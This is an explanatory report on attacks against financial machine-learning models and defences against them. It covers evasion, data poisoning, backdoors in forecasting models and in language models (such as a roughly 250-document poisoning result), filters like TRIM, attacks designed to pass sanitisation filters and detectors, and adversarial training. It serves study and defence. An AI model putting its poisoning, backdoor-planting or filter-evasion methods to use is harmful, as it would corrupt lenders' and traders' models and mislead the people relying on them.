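In 2015, the futures trader Michael Coscia became the first person convicted by a US jury under the ban. In 2011 he had used a program that placed a small buy order and then much larger sell orders. Other traders saw what looked like heavy selling and lowered their prices, the small order went through, and the program cancelled the large ones within a fraction of a second. It then did the reverse to sell at a higher price. Coscia made about $1.4 million in under three months. A judge sentenced him to three years in prison in 2016.

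Coscia's automated program followed a trick that a person had devised, and it needed no gradient. It also left clear evidence. When an appeals court upheld the verdict in 2017, it noted that about 36% of his small orders on one exchange went through, compared with 0.08% of his large ones. Someone who computed which orders to place and then cancelled them would leave similar evidence and could face the same charge.

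In the best-known case of false news, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account on 23 April 2013 and posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow Jones index fell by about 1% within minutes, and the S&P 500 companies briefly lost about $136 billion in value. Prices recovered almost as quickly once the agency said the report was false. Many observers blamed programs that trade on news, but people were selling too, and it is unclear how much of the selling came from each. The hackers didn't have to disguise anything or know how any model worked, because they controlled a source that traders trusted.

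### Do real attackers compute gradients?

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures and misuse, and found no real incident involving adversarial examples or gradients. They also carried out the phishing study described earlier, in which attackers used only simple image edits.

They explain this mainly by the effort an attack takes. A real attacker picks the easiest method that works, while researchers tend to count queries and ignore people's time. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a hidden detector, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Real systems also have several layers. Facebook's spam defences, for example, try to block mass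 attempts before they reach the most sophisticated models, which makes it harder for attackers to learn from those models' outputs.

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) raises a related doubt about some supposedly real cases. Academics attacked working products without malice, and it isn't clear who else would want to attack them.

The argument from cost is persuasive, but the lack of known incidents is weaker evidence than it seems. A false income on a loan application looks the same whether the borrower guessed it or computed it, and a bank that discovers such an attack has little reason to publicise it. Apruzzese and colleagues say they can't yet prove their answer.

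Attacks are also becoming easier to carry out. The code for FraudBench is public, and an AI agent can now do much of the work of adapting such code to a new target. *Botnets, adversarial attacks and data poisoning top leaders' AI threat list* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the accounting firm PwC judges that leading AI models can find and exploit unknown software flaws with minimal human involvement. Automation reduces the human time an attack takes, a factor that Apruzzese and colleagues say researchers overlook. However, it may simply produce many more crude attacks, because an agent can fill in 500 slightly different loan forms without using a gradient. Automation also doesn't give an outsider access to a trading firm's private model.

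There seems to be no publicly confirmed case from 2025 or 2026 of someone using computed perturbations against a financial model. In the neighbouring field of network security, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to avoid detection. Companies are worried about attacks on AI systems, although this doesn't show that they have experienced any. When PwC surveyed 3,934 business and technology leaders between May and July 2026, half of the security and technology executives put such attacks among their five biggest gaps in preparedness.

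### What the law asks of lenders

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals as high-risk. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. Developers must state the accuracy levels in the instructions for use. The systems must also resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their outputs or performance. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause errors.

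Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum robust accuracy or perturbation budget, so a lender must decide which attacks are realistic enough to test. It's also debatable whether an applicant who adjusts their own form counts as an unauthorised outsider. The 2024 act applied these duties to credit scoring from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and the Council agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027. The high-risk category for credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud, and the act's list of high-risk uses doesn't mention share-price forecasting or trading.

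## How does corrupted training data change financial predictions, and can it be filtered out?

Lenders, insurers and trading firms regularly retrain their models on records that outsiders helped to create, such as loan applications, insurance claims and news reports. This gives some outsiders a chance to poison the model with false records. A developer can prevent most of the damage by filtering the data if the false records differ noticeably from the rest and the developer knows roughly how many there are. But few developers know that number, and a careful attacker will try to make the false records resemble real ones.

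### One optimisation inside another

Because poisoning changes the model's parameters, the attacker has to work out how the developer's training program will respond to the false records. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, write this as one optimisation inside another:

choose P to maximise W(T, θ̂), where θ̂ is the θ that minimises L(D ∪ P, θ)

D is the clean training data, P is the set of records the attacker adds, and L is the loss that training minimises. The inner problem is ordinary training, which produces the parameters θ̂. The outer problem is the attacker's, and its score W is the trained model's error on a separate set of clean cases, T.

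Suppose a model predicts y from a single feature x with a line through the origin, y = wx. Least squares sets the slope to

w = Σxy / Σx²

Ten records at (1, 1) give a slope of 10/10 = 1. Adding one false record at (1, 0) lowers the slope to 10/11, or 0.91, while adding one at (3, 0) instead lowers it to 10/19, or 0.53. Nine false records at (1, 0) would lower the slope as much as the one at (3, 0), because a record's contribution to the denominator grows with the square of x. The attacker's score, measured as the average squared error on the clean records, is 0.008 in the first case and 0.22 in the second. Limiting the number of false records therefore does little to limit the damage unless their values are also limited.

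An attacker can use a gradient to search for the most effective false record, much as in evasion. With a false record at (a, b), the slope is (10 + ab)/(10 + a²). At (3, 0), the slope falls at a rate of 0.17 per unit as a rises and 0.16 per unit as b falls. Both changes move the record further from the clean data, so the search ends at the edge of the attacker's permitted range. Jagielski and colleagues likewise found that the most effective false records lie near the corners of the permitted range, where features take their highest or lowest values.

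An attacker can use a formula to calculate how each false record changes a linear model's trained parameters, but has to approximate the effect for a neural network. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, note that the exact calculation takes time proportional to the cube of the number of parameters, which makes it too slow for a network with millions of them.

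### Labels, features and whole records

The attacker can alter existing records instead of adding new ones. Each row of the table starts from the same ten records at (1, 1).

| What the attacker does | Example | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 1.00 |
| Changes one label | (1, 1) becomes (1, 0) | 0.90 |
| Changes one feature | (1, 1) becomes (3, 1) | 0.67 |
| Inserts one record | adds (3, 0) | 0.53 |

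An insurance employee could change labels by marking fraudulent claims as honest. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) points out that this leaves the rest of each record looking normal, and cites work by Biggio and colleagues in which well-chosen label changes harmed even models trained to be robust. A broker could change features by misstating borrowers' incomes, while the lender still correctly records whether they repay.

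Adding records to training data probably requires less access than other ways of corrupting it. A fraud ring could open accounts, keep them in good standing for a year, and so train the bank's model to classify similar customers as safe. Every record would be accurate, so it is hard to call them false data.

### Backdoors and slow drift

A backdoor can leave ordinary predictions unchanged. Suppose the ten records also have a second feature, t, which is 0 in all of them. The attacker adds one record with x = 1, t = 1 and y = 0. The model y = wx + ut now fits all eleven records perfectly, with w = 1 and u = −1. Its predictions for inputs with t = 0 are the same as before, but anyone who sets t to 1 lowers the prediction by 1. Adding ten million clean records would not remove the backdoor, because t is 0 in all of them and so none contradicts the false record.

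Slow drift depends on repeated retraining, which lets an attacker add a little poison each time. Many financial models are retrained on new data every few weeks or months. Zeng and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhan and colleagues in which the attacker inserted a few malicious records per round. The model's error rate was 0% after the first round, 0.21% after the fifth and 0.73% after the tenth, but 30% after the fifteenth. A bank that watched only its error rate would have little warning of such a jump. However, the experiment used artificial two-dimensional data, so its timing doesn't show how quickly a real credit model would fail.

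### General damage and chosen errors

T in the formula determines the type of attack. If T is a broad sample of clean cases, the attacker wants to cause general damage (availability poisoning). If T contains only a few chosen cases, the poisoning is targeted, and the attacker has good reason to avoid changing predictions for other cases. A fraudster who wants one type of payment approved gains nothing from ruining the whole model, since the bank would notice and replace it.

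Damage to a model's overall accuracy tends to show up when the developer tests it. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, notes that abnormal test errors may reveal changed labels, although only after the developer has paid for the training. Errors limited to cases the attacker chose can escape this test. In the example with the code t, accuracy on clean data is the same with and without the poisoning, to the last decimal place.

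Zeng and colleagues report a similar result for face recognition, which some payment and login systems use. Kutbi added a small visual trigger to a few training photographs and labeled them all as the same person. The attack worked nearly every time, and accuracy on ordinary faces hardly changed.

### Loans, drug doses and house prices

Jagielski and colleagues tested general damage on three datasets: interest rates on Lending Club loans, patients' doses of the blood thinner warfarin, and house prices. They used 1,400 records from each, and false records made up 4% to 20% of the training data. The models were linear, mainly ridge and LASSO, two common types that penalise large weights.

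The best attack raised the average squared error to as much as 155.7 times its original value. When 20% of the training records for warfarin dosing were false, half of the doses predicted by LASSO changed by at least 139%. When 8% were false, half changed by about 75% or more.

The loan model was less affected. The table gives the average squared error of LASSO with 20% false records, with the values to be predicted scaled from 0 to 1. The last column, the square root of the third, is roughly the size of a typical error.

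| Data | Older attack | Best attack shown | Typical error under the best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan interest rates | 0.027 | 0.038 | 19% of the range |
| House prices | 0.054 | 0.369 | 61% of the range |

Jagielski and colleagues tentatively suggest that the loan model was less damaged than the house model because interest rates don't have a linear relation with the features. The clean loan records were already scattered widely around the model's predictions, so the attacker had less room to place false records farther out. A model with a high initial error will also show a smaller relative increase. Another possible reason, which they don't test, is that the loan model had more clean data for each weight, since the two datasets had the same number of records but the loan data had 89 features and the house data 275. This offers a lender little reassurance, since the loan model was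 less damaged partly because it was less accurate in the first place.

The attacker didn't need the actual training data. When Jagielski and colleagues calculated the false records from a different sample of loans, the resulting error was between 1% lower and 11% higher than when they used the training data itself. Lending Club published its loan records, so an outsider could easily have obtained such a sample. This would be harder with a bank that keeps its records private.

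### A trading loss and a fraud detector

Two studies of financial models are the source of much larger claims about small amounts of poison. Neither claim holds up well.

Gallagher, Pitropakis and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating machine learning attacks on financial time series models*, trained a small neural network to give a buy or sell signal from 30 days of Google share prices. They simulated trading on the training data, found the 10% of 30-day windows that lost the most money, and swapped their buy and sell labels. The clean model presumably lost money on those windows because its signals were wrong, so a new model trained on the swapped labels was taught that the most expensive mistakes were correct.

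In the original experiment, the clean model made a profit of $2,748 and the poisoned model lost $915. Zeng and colleagues report that the attack raised losses by more than 130%, but the clean model had no loss, and the $3,663 difference is 133% of its profit. Accuracy fell only slightly, as one would expect from an attack aimed at the costliest trades.

It is not clear how much of that fall the labels caused. Gallagher and colleagues report loss function values of 4.95 and 2.65 for two models trained on clean data, and attribute the difference to random starting parameters. The poisoned model's value was 5.8, which is 0.85 above the first clean model, while the two clean models differ by 2.3. Gallagher and colleagues compared one clean model with one poisoned model, on one share, and did not try swapping a random 10% of labels. Repeating the comparison a few dozen times with different starting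 parameters would have shown how much of the fall was due to the labels.

The attacker would also have to alter the firm's stored training data, because the market sets the labels. The attackers Gallagher and colleagues have in mind are insiders and network intruders.

Kure, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) randomly flipped 5% of the labels in a set of one million insurance claims and trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. They report in *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models* that recall, the share of frauds the model caught, fell from 88% to 47%, and accuracy fell from 97.2% to 74.5%.

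Their figures contradict one another. The accuracy, recall and false-alarm rates are consistent only if 20% of the claims were fraudulent before the poisoning and 45% after it, but flipping 5% of labels would raise a 20% share only to 23%. The clean model's reported precision (79% of its fraud alarms were correct) implies that about 2% of the claims were fraudulent, rather than 20%.

The reported drop in recall could come entirely from wrong labels in the test set. The researchers describe flipping labels before splitting the data into training and test sets, so some of the flipped labels probably ended up in the test set. A model that correctly classified an honest claim mislabeled "fraud" would then appear to have missed a fraud. If 5.6% of claims were really fraudulent, an undamaged model that caught 88% of them would appear to catch 47%.

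Kure and colleagues also write that their defences restored accuracy by 15% to 20% on average, but they report results only for clean and poisoned models.

### Backdoors in forecasting models

A forecasting model learns to predict the next values in a series, so its training data has no separate labels. In *BACKTIME*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) planted a backdoor by writing two patterns into the historical data, one straight after the other. The first pattern, four time steps long, is the trigger, and the second, seven steps long, is the forecast the attacker wants. A model trained on enough of these pairs learns to forecast the second pattern after the first.

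They poisoned 3% of the time points, choosing those that a clean model had predicted poorly because these proved easier to attack. A second network generated each trigger from the values just before it, so an attacker could produce one in real time without knowing future values. The table gives the results for one road-traffic dataset, averaged over three forecasting networks.

| Training data | Error on clean inputs | Distance of the forecast from the attacker's pattern |
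|---|---|---|
| Clean | 17.3 | 35.6 |
| Poisoned, random trigger | 18.1 | 22.0 |
| Poisoned, designed trigger | 18.2 | 17.5 |

The random trigger produced three-quarters of the reduction, so most of the effect on this dataset came from planting a repeated pattern, regardless of which one. The clean error rose by about 5%, which a developer could easily attribute to chance.

Lin and colleagues used no financial data. Xiang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BadTime*, included exchange rates and tried to control 96 or more future steps instead of 12. For exchange rates, the forecasts' average distance from the attacker's pattern across six networks was 0.55 without poisoning, 0.51 with the BackTime method and 0.20 with their own. BackTime was designed for short forecasts, so the comparison favours the newer method. Across all seven datasets, the error on clean inputs changed by less than 1% on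 average. They poisoned 10% of the training samples in the main tests, but the attack still worked with 1%.

Part of the improvement came from choosing different samples to poison. Xiang and colleagues mixed samples whose true future already resembled the target pattern with samples whose future looked nothing like it. The second group is harder to learn, but it forces the model to associate the pattern with the trigger, because nothing else in those samples predicts the pattern. The researchers also gave the poisoned samples extra weight in the loss function so that the far more numerous clean samples would not outweigh them.

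An attacker can set those weights only by controlling the training program. Xiang and colleagues assume that the attacker is an outside company the victim has hired to train the model. A trading firm that trains its own models would not face this version of the attack, but it might face the BackTime version if it bought corrupted price histories.

Using the backdoor is also difficult, because the trigger replaces 14 consecutive values in each of two exchange rates. Nobody could produce those values by trading in a market as large as foreign exchange, so the attacker would need to control the data feed. Someone with that much access could try evasion without poisoning the training data, and the backdoor's main advantage would be a more dependable result.

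Screening the data for anomalies did not reveal the triggers. Two detectors averaged between 0.44 and 0.63 against the BadTime triggers, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same detectors scored 0.63 to 1.00 on a crude shift of three standard deviations, so they were working. Lin and colleagues had found BackTime almost as hard to detect, with scores of 0.50 to 0.65, but Xiang and colleagues measured 0.60 to 0.80 for it on three datasets.

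Retraining was more effective than screening. When the victim continued training the finished model on half of the original clean data, the backdoor almost disappeared. The other repairs Xiang and colleagues tried, such as removing network units that stay inactive on clean inputs, were less effective. But a firm that outsources training to save money may not want to redo half of the training itself. Cryptographers have also built backdoors that, under standard assumptions, no efficient test can find.

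### How many documents does a language model need?

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The attack was unreliable with 100 poisoned documents, but about 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

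A larger training dataset may not protect a model against a backdoor. Researchers had usually described poisoning budgets as a percentage of the training data, which suggests that an attacker must corrupt more data as the dataset grows. But in the example with the code t, clean text that never contains the trigger doesn't counteract the poisoned documents, however much of it there is. This intuition comes from a linear model, and nobody has confirmed that it explains what happens in large networks.

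The result has limits. In the main experiments, the trigger made the model produce gibberish, which is easy to teach and easy to notice. A financial attacker would want something subtler, such as a favourable reading of all news about one company, and might need many more documents. The largest model tested was also small compared with leading commercial ones. Souly and colleagues placed the documents directly in the training data, whereas an outsider would have to get them past any filtering the developer applies to web pages.

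The number 250 also doesn't apply to general damage, because clean records contradict the false ones, and having more clean records greatly reduces the damage. In the slope example, one false record at (3, 0) lowers the slope to 0.53 among ten clean records, but only to 0.99 among 1,000.

### Training on the records that agree

Jagielski and colleagues proposed a filter called TRIM. It assumes that the developer knows how many clean records there are, n, but not which ones they are. It then works as follows:

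1. Pick n records at random and fit the model to them.
2. Measure how far every record, including those left out, is from the model's prediction.
3. Keep the n records with the smallest errors and fit the model again.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the loss stops falling.

With the ten clean records and the false one at (3, 0), TRIM's first random choice might include the false record and nine clean ones. The slope is then 9/18 = 0.5, so each clean record is off by 0.5 and the false one by 1.5. TRIM drops the false record, refits, and gets a slope of 1.

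In the experiments, TRIM brought the error to within 1% of the clean model's in all cases. It took about 0.02 seconds on the house data.

Jagielski and colleagues proved a bound for it as well. Let α be the number of false records for each clean one, and assume it is below 1. For ordinary least squares, there is a group containing at least a share 1 − α of the clean records for which

error of the filtered model on that group ≤ (error of the clean model) / (1 − α)

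With 20 false records for every 100 clean ones, the filtered model's average squared error on at least 80 of the clean records is at most 1.25 times the clean model's. The proof requires no assumptions about how the attacker chose the false records or how the clean data are distributed, which is unusual for a result of this kind.

The bound doesn't limit the error on the other 20 clean records, which may be the ones a lender cares about most, for example if they are the unusual borrowers. It also applies only to the best possible choice of n records, which TRIM may not find. Suppose the false record is at (10, 0). If TRIM's first choice includes it, the slope is 9/109, or 0.08. Each clean record is then off by 0.92 and the false one by only 0.83, because it has pulled the line toward itself. TRIM therefore keeps the false record, discards a clean one and stops with a slope of 0.08. Ten of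 the eleven possible starting choices lead to this result. A simple check on the range of x would remove the false record, so TRIM needs to be combined with such checks.

### Guessing the amount of poison

TRIM also requires the number of false records as an input. Jagielski and colleagues gave it the correct number. Müller and colleagues object that a real developer doesn't know this number, which may well be zero.

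They used the same three types of data to test how much the assumed amount of poison affects TRIM. The data contained 4% poison, and they set the assumed amount to values from 0% to 10%. TRIM's results depended heavily on this setting. If it was too low, some of the poison stayed in, and if it was too high, TRIM discarded useful clean records. They proposed a version that searches for the right amount itself, and report that it consistently did better than the original on 26 datasets.

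Overestimating the share of corrupted data could be especially harmful in finance because the rarest records are often the most valuable. Suppose 30 of 1,000 loans default and the model gives every borrower a low probability of default. The defaults are then the records the model fits worst, so a lender who set a filter like TRIM to discard 4% of the data, or 40 records, could lose all 30. The new model would then have no defaults to learn from.

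### When robust methods make things worse

Statisticians had methods for dealing with bad records long before anyone studied poisoning. Huber regression limits the influence of records with large errors. RANSAC fits models to random subsets of the data to find one that fits most of the records. RONI, which security researchers devised for spam filters, discards a record if including it makes the model noticeably worse on a small test set. The table shows how these methods performed against the most effective attack on a ridge model that predicts house prices.

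| Defence | Error compared with the clean model |
|---|---|
| None | 60 times |
| Huber regression | about 198 times |
| RONI | about 71 times |
| RANSAC | 4.7 times |
| TRIM | within 1% |

Two of the three older methods were worse than doing nothing. RONI is designed to detect individual records with a large effect, such as a spam message containing every word in the dictionary. It finds little when the attacker spreads the damage over many records.

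Huber regression can backfire, as the slope example shows if the method limits the influence of any error above 0.1. With the false record at (3, 0), it works very well, giving a slope of 0.97 compared with 0.53 for least squares. With a false record at (12, 0), it gives 0.007, which is worse than the 0.06 from least squares. This record pulls the line so close to itself that the ten clean records have the large errors, so Huber regression limits the influence of the clean records instead.

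This probably explains why the two studies seem to contradict each other. When Müller and colleagues added 2% poison to the warfarin data, the typical dose error rose by 29% for the median model but only 1% for Huber regression. Their attack kept the features of real patients and moved only the dose to the opposite extreme, like the false record at (1, 0). Jagielski and colleagues' attack could also change the features. So a developer who tests a filter against one attack learns little about how well it will work against another.

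The studies also disagree about how normal the false records look. Jagielski and colleagues say the older methods failed because the false records resemble the clean data. One of their attacks draws records with the same averages and correlations as the clean data, then moves them to the corners. Müller and colleagues say the resulting records form isolated clusters where real records are rare. They found that this attack failed on non-linear models, which can fit both the clusters and the real data. Many lenders use non-linear models, such as decision trees, so attacks that put wrong labels on realistic records probably threaten them more.

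### Attacks designed to pass the filter

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, designed attacks to evade the filters. They added the filter's rules to the attacker's optimisation as constraints, which limited the search to records the filter would accept. They also placed the false records close together, so that a filter that looks for records with no near neighbours misses them.

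With 3% poisoned training data, a spam filter's error rate rose from 3% to 24%, and a film review classifier's rose from 12% to 29%. Filters that screen training data stopped older attacks that had not been designed with them in mind. Both text classifiers used thousands of features, which gave the attacker more ways to craft poisoned examples than a credit model with 20 features would.

Backdoors pose a different problem for TRIM, which removes the records with the largest errors. In the example with the code t, the trained model fits the false record perfectly, so the record's error gives no basis for removing it.

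Repeated retraining can also weaken a filter that compares new records with the current model. Suppose a lender retrains on ten new records each month and rejects any that are more than 0.2 away from the current prediction. Eight are honest, at (1, 1), and an attacker places the other two at x = 3, exactly 0.2 below the model's line. The slope falls from 1 to 0.95 in the first month. The filter now measures from this lower line, so the attacker can submit lower values the next month. The slope falls to 0.92, then 0.90, and eventually approaches 0.85. The total fall is about three times that of the first month, even though every record passes the filter. Comparing new records with a fixed older model would prevent this, but it would also reject honest records after a real change in the market.

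Knowing who supplied each record helps with several of these problems. Müller and colleagues point out that 59 contributors each supplied an average of 1.7% of the warfarin dataset, so one dishonest contributor could poison about 2% of it. A lender that accepted no more than 2% of its training records from any one broker, and assumed that at most one broker was corrupt, could give TRIM 2% as the upper limit on poisoned records. This limit would not help against a fraud ring that applied through fifty brokers.

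## How well can training and screening protect a model?

To resist evasion, in which an attacker changes the inputs to a finished model, a developer can train the model on attacked inputs or screen each input before the model uses it. Filtering the training data does not stop this kind of attack. Training on attacked inputs has worked best so far, but even the most accurate image classifier trained this way gets about a quarter of attacked pictures wrong. Many other defences did well in their inventors' tests but failed against attacks designed to defeat them.

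### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for parameters that keep it small even after an attacker has done as much harm as the budget allows. Mądry and colleagues write this as

minimise over θ the average of [the largest L(θ, x + δ, y) over every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε]

The training program alternates between attacking the model and correcting it:

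1. Take a small batch of training examples.
2. Keep the parameters fixed and search for the most harmful change to each example, usually with several steps of PGD.
3. Replace each example with its altered version, but keep the correct label.
4. Adjust the parameters slightly to lower the loss on the altered examples.
5. Repeat with a new batch and a new search, because the model has changed.

The fraud model gave the flagged payment a score of 0.2, with weights of 2, −1 and 0.5. If an attacker can change each feature by at most 0.1, they can lower the score by 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.35, which raises the loss from 0.60 to 0.77. Adversarial training adjusts the weights to reduce this higher loss. In any linear model, an attacker who can change each feature by at most ε can shift the score by up to ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. A weight therefore helps only if its feature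 separates the classes by more than the attacker can move it.

If the worst-case loss were small for every example, no attack within the budget could succeed. In practice, training corrects only the errors that its own search finds, so the defence is weak if the search is weak. Mądry and colleagues also found that a network needs to be considerably larger to resist attacks than to classify clean pictures.

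Training on manipulated inputs protects a model mostly against the type of change used in training. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, note that training only on ℓ∞ attacks, which limit the change to each input value, gives limited robustness under other measures of change. A lender that trains its model against small changes to every field may still be vulnerable to a large change in one field.

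The repeated attacks also take computing time. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that a ten-step attack makes each training step take nine times as much computing. The increase matters a great deal for large image networks but very little for a small price model trained on 2,500 days of data.

### The best results so far

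RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks defended image classifiers by their lowest accuracy under any known attack. Its standard test is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Two of these are versions of PGD, and another is Square Attack, which needs no gradient. The main ranking uses CIFAR-10 and lets the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 levels out of 255.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
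|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best from 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Best from 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Robust accuracy is lower when there are more classes. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best network on RobustBench has 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.66% robust accuracy.

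Progress on the leaderboard appears to have stopped. When *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed the leaderboard's 98 defended CIFAR-10 models in July 2026, the newest dated from 2024. Researchers may have run out of improvements, or they may have moved on to language models and stopped submitting.

### Would more computing close the gap?

Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million computer-generated pictures, and fitted a formula to the results:

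loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants estimated from the data. Increasing N and D shrinks the first two terms but not E. The formula predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, even with unlimited training pictures of perfect quality. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. That is about a billion times the computation used for the paper's best network.

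To find out why accuracy would level off, three members of the team classified the 2,629 attacked pictures that had fooled this network. Assuming they would have classified all the other pictures correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted limit. The team judged that 727 of the pictures no longer clearly showed the labelled object. The attack had altered some of these so that most people, like the network, saw a different animal or vehicle. Without the 727 pictures, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%.

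The close match between people and the formula is weak evidence because only three people took part, all of whom worked on the project. They also misclassified more than a tenth of the same pictures before the attack, according to the paper's figures. Still, it seems right that an attack within a budget of 8 levels sometimes changes the correct answer, as a manipulator's real trades can.

More data will be harder to obtain in finance than for images. The best image networks were trained on hundreds of millions of artificial pictures, and people can check that an artificial picture of a horse looks like a horse. A program that generated artificial trading days would have to model how today's data relates to tomorrow's price, which is what the forecaster is being trained to predict.

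### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task in which robustness conflicts with accuracy. The correct label is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Many weak features each have a standard deviation of 1 and an average only slightly on the label's side of zero.

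Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each averaging 0.03 times the label. A single weak feature barely helps predict the label, but the mean of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign gives the correct label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 can change an average of +0.03 to −0.03, which reduces accuracy to 0.1%. A model that uses only the strong feature stays 95% accurate under the attack because a shift of 0.06 can't turn +1 into −1.

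No model can do very well on both measures. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, for this task,

robust accuracy ≤ 19 × (error rate on clean data)

A model with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. Each limit is 19 times the model's clean error rate, and the 19 is 95% divided by 5%. After the attack, 95% of the +1 cases have a strong feature of +1 and weak features that point to −1. So do 5% of the unaltered −1 cases, where the strong feature is wrong. The model can't distinguish the two groups, so if it follows the strong feature and predicts +1, it gets at most 19 attacked cases right for each unaltered case it gets wrong.

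*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that accuracy and robustness need not conflict when the classes are well separated. If any two inputs with different correct answers are more than 2ε apart, a model can give every point the label of the nearest class, and changing an input by up to ε will not alter its answer. Standard image datasets are separated in this way, so the loss of accuracy on images would have to come from the training methods rather than the task. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise attributes the loss to the difficulty of learning robust classifiers that also work on new data.

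So far, though, robust models have nearly always had drawbacks. Bunzel compared 184 robust models with ordinary models of the same or a similar design.

| Task and budget | Average loss of clean accuracy (points) | Exact design matches only |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length 0.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per colour value | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per colour value | 17.5 | 14.0 |
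| ImageNet, 4/255 per colour value | 8.5 | 8.5 |

These averages include many old models. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models average 93.65% clean accuracy, only about two points below ordinary networks of similar design. Most of the ten were trained on millions of extra artificial images, which might have improved an ordinary network too, so the accuracy lost by making a model robust may be more than two points.

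### What a lost point means for a price model

The reply about separated classes is of little help in price forecasting, because the data for days before a rise and days before a fall overlap almost completely. There may also be no strong feature for the model to rely on instead.

Suppose a linear model uses five independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1. One averages 0.08 on days before a rise and −0.08 on days before a fall. Each of the other four averages 0.04 before a rise and −0.04 before a fall. These averages are invented. The table compares the model that is most accurate on clean data with the one that has the highest robust accuracy at each budget. Robust accuracy assumes that the attacker knows the outcome.

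| Budget per feature | Ordinary model, attacked | Robust model, not attacked | Robust model, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.5% | 54.5% | 54.5% |
| 0.02 | 52.8% | 54.4% | 52.9% |
| 0.04 | 51.1% | 53.2% | 51.6% |
| 0.06 | 49.4% | 53.2% | 50.8% |
| 0.10 | 46.1% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

At a budget of 0.04, the robust model does not use the four weaker features. At 0.10, it uses none of the five and makes the same forecast every day, so its output is perfectly consistent but useless for prediction.

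The robust model for a budget of 0.04 is 1.3 points less accurate than the ordinary model on normal days and about half a point more accurate on days with an attack. If the firm needs to be right 52% of the time to cover its trading costs, the loss on normal days cuts its margin from 2.5 points to 1.2. The robust model would have the higher average accuracy only if attacks occurred on at least about three days in four. At the other budgets, attacks would have to occur on roughly half of all days or more.

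Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training raised accuracy on unmanipulated handwritten digits when there were few training examples, probably because it discouraged the network from fitting noise. The effect was weaker on CIFAR-10. Price data is scarce and noisy, so a price model might benefit too. However, the share-price model that Nehemya and colleagues retrained on one fixed perturbation lost about half its skill.

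The case for adversarial training is stronger in lending than in price prediction. Default and fraud are usually easier to predict than tomorrow's price, and a lender can restrict the training attacks to fields that applicants fill in. This pushes the model toward relying more on credit-bureau records, which applicants can't edit.

### Detecting altered inputs

A detector is meant to recognise altered inputs so that the system can reject them or send them to a person. NIST notes that Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods, and that detecting adversarial examples has proved as hard as classifying them correctly.

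The two problems are linked because a perfect detector could be turned into a robust classifier. Suppose a detector accepts every unaltered input and rejects every change of up to ε that would cause an error. Given a suspicious input, a developer could search everything within ε/2 of it for an input that the detector accepts and use the model's answer for that one. If the attacker moved the original by no more than ε/2, the search will succeed because the original is within range. Any other input it finds is within ε of the original, so the detector would have rejected it if the model's answer were wrong. The search might be far too slow to be practical, but the argument is a good reason to doubt any detector that seems much stronger than the best robust classifiers.

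Attackers can also target the detector. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) describe a method that defeats many detectors. The attacker picks a real input from another class and alters the original input until the network's internal values for the two match, so a detector that examines those values finds nothing unusual.

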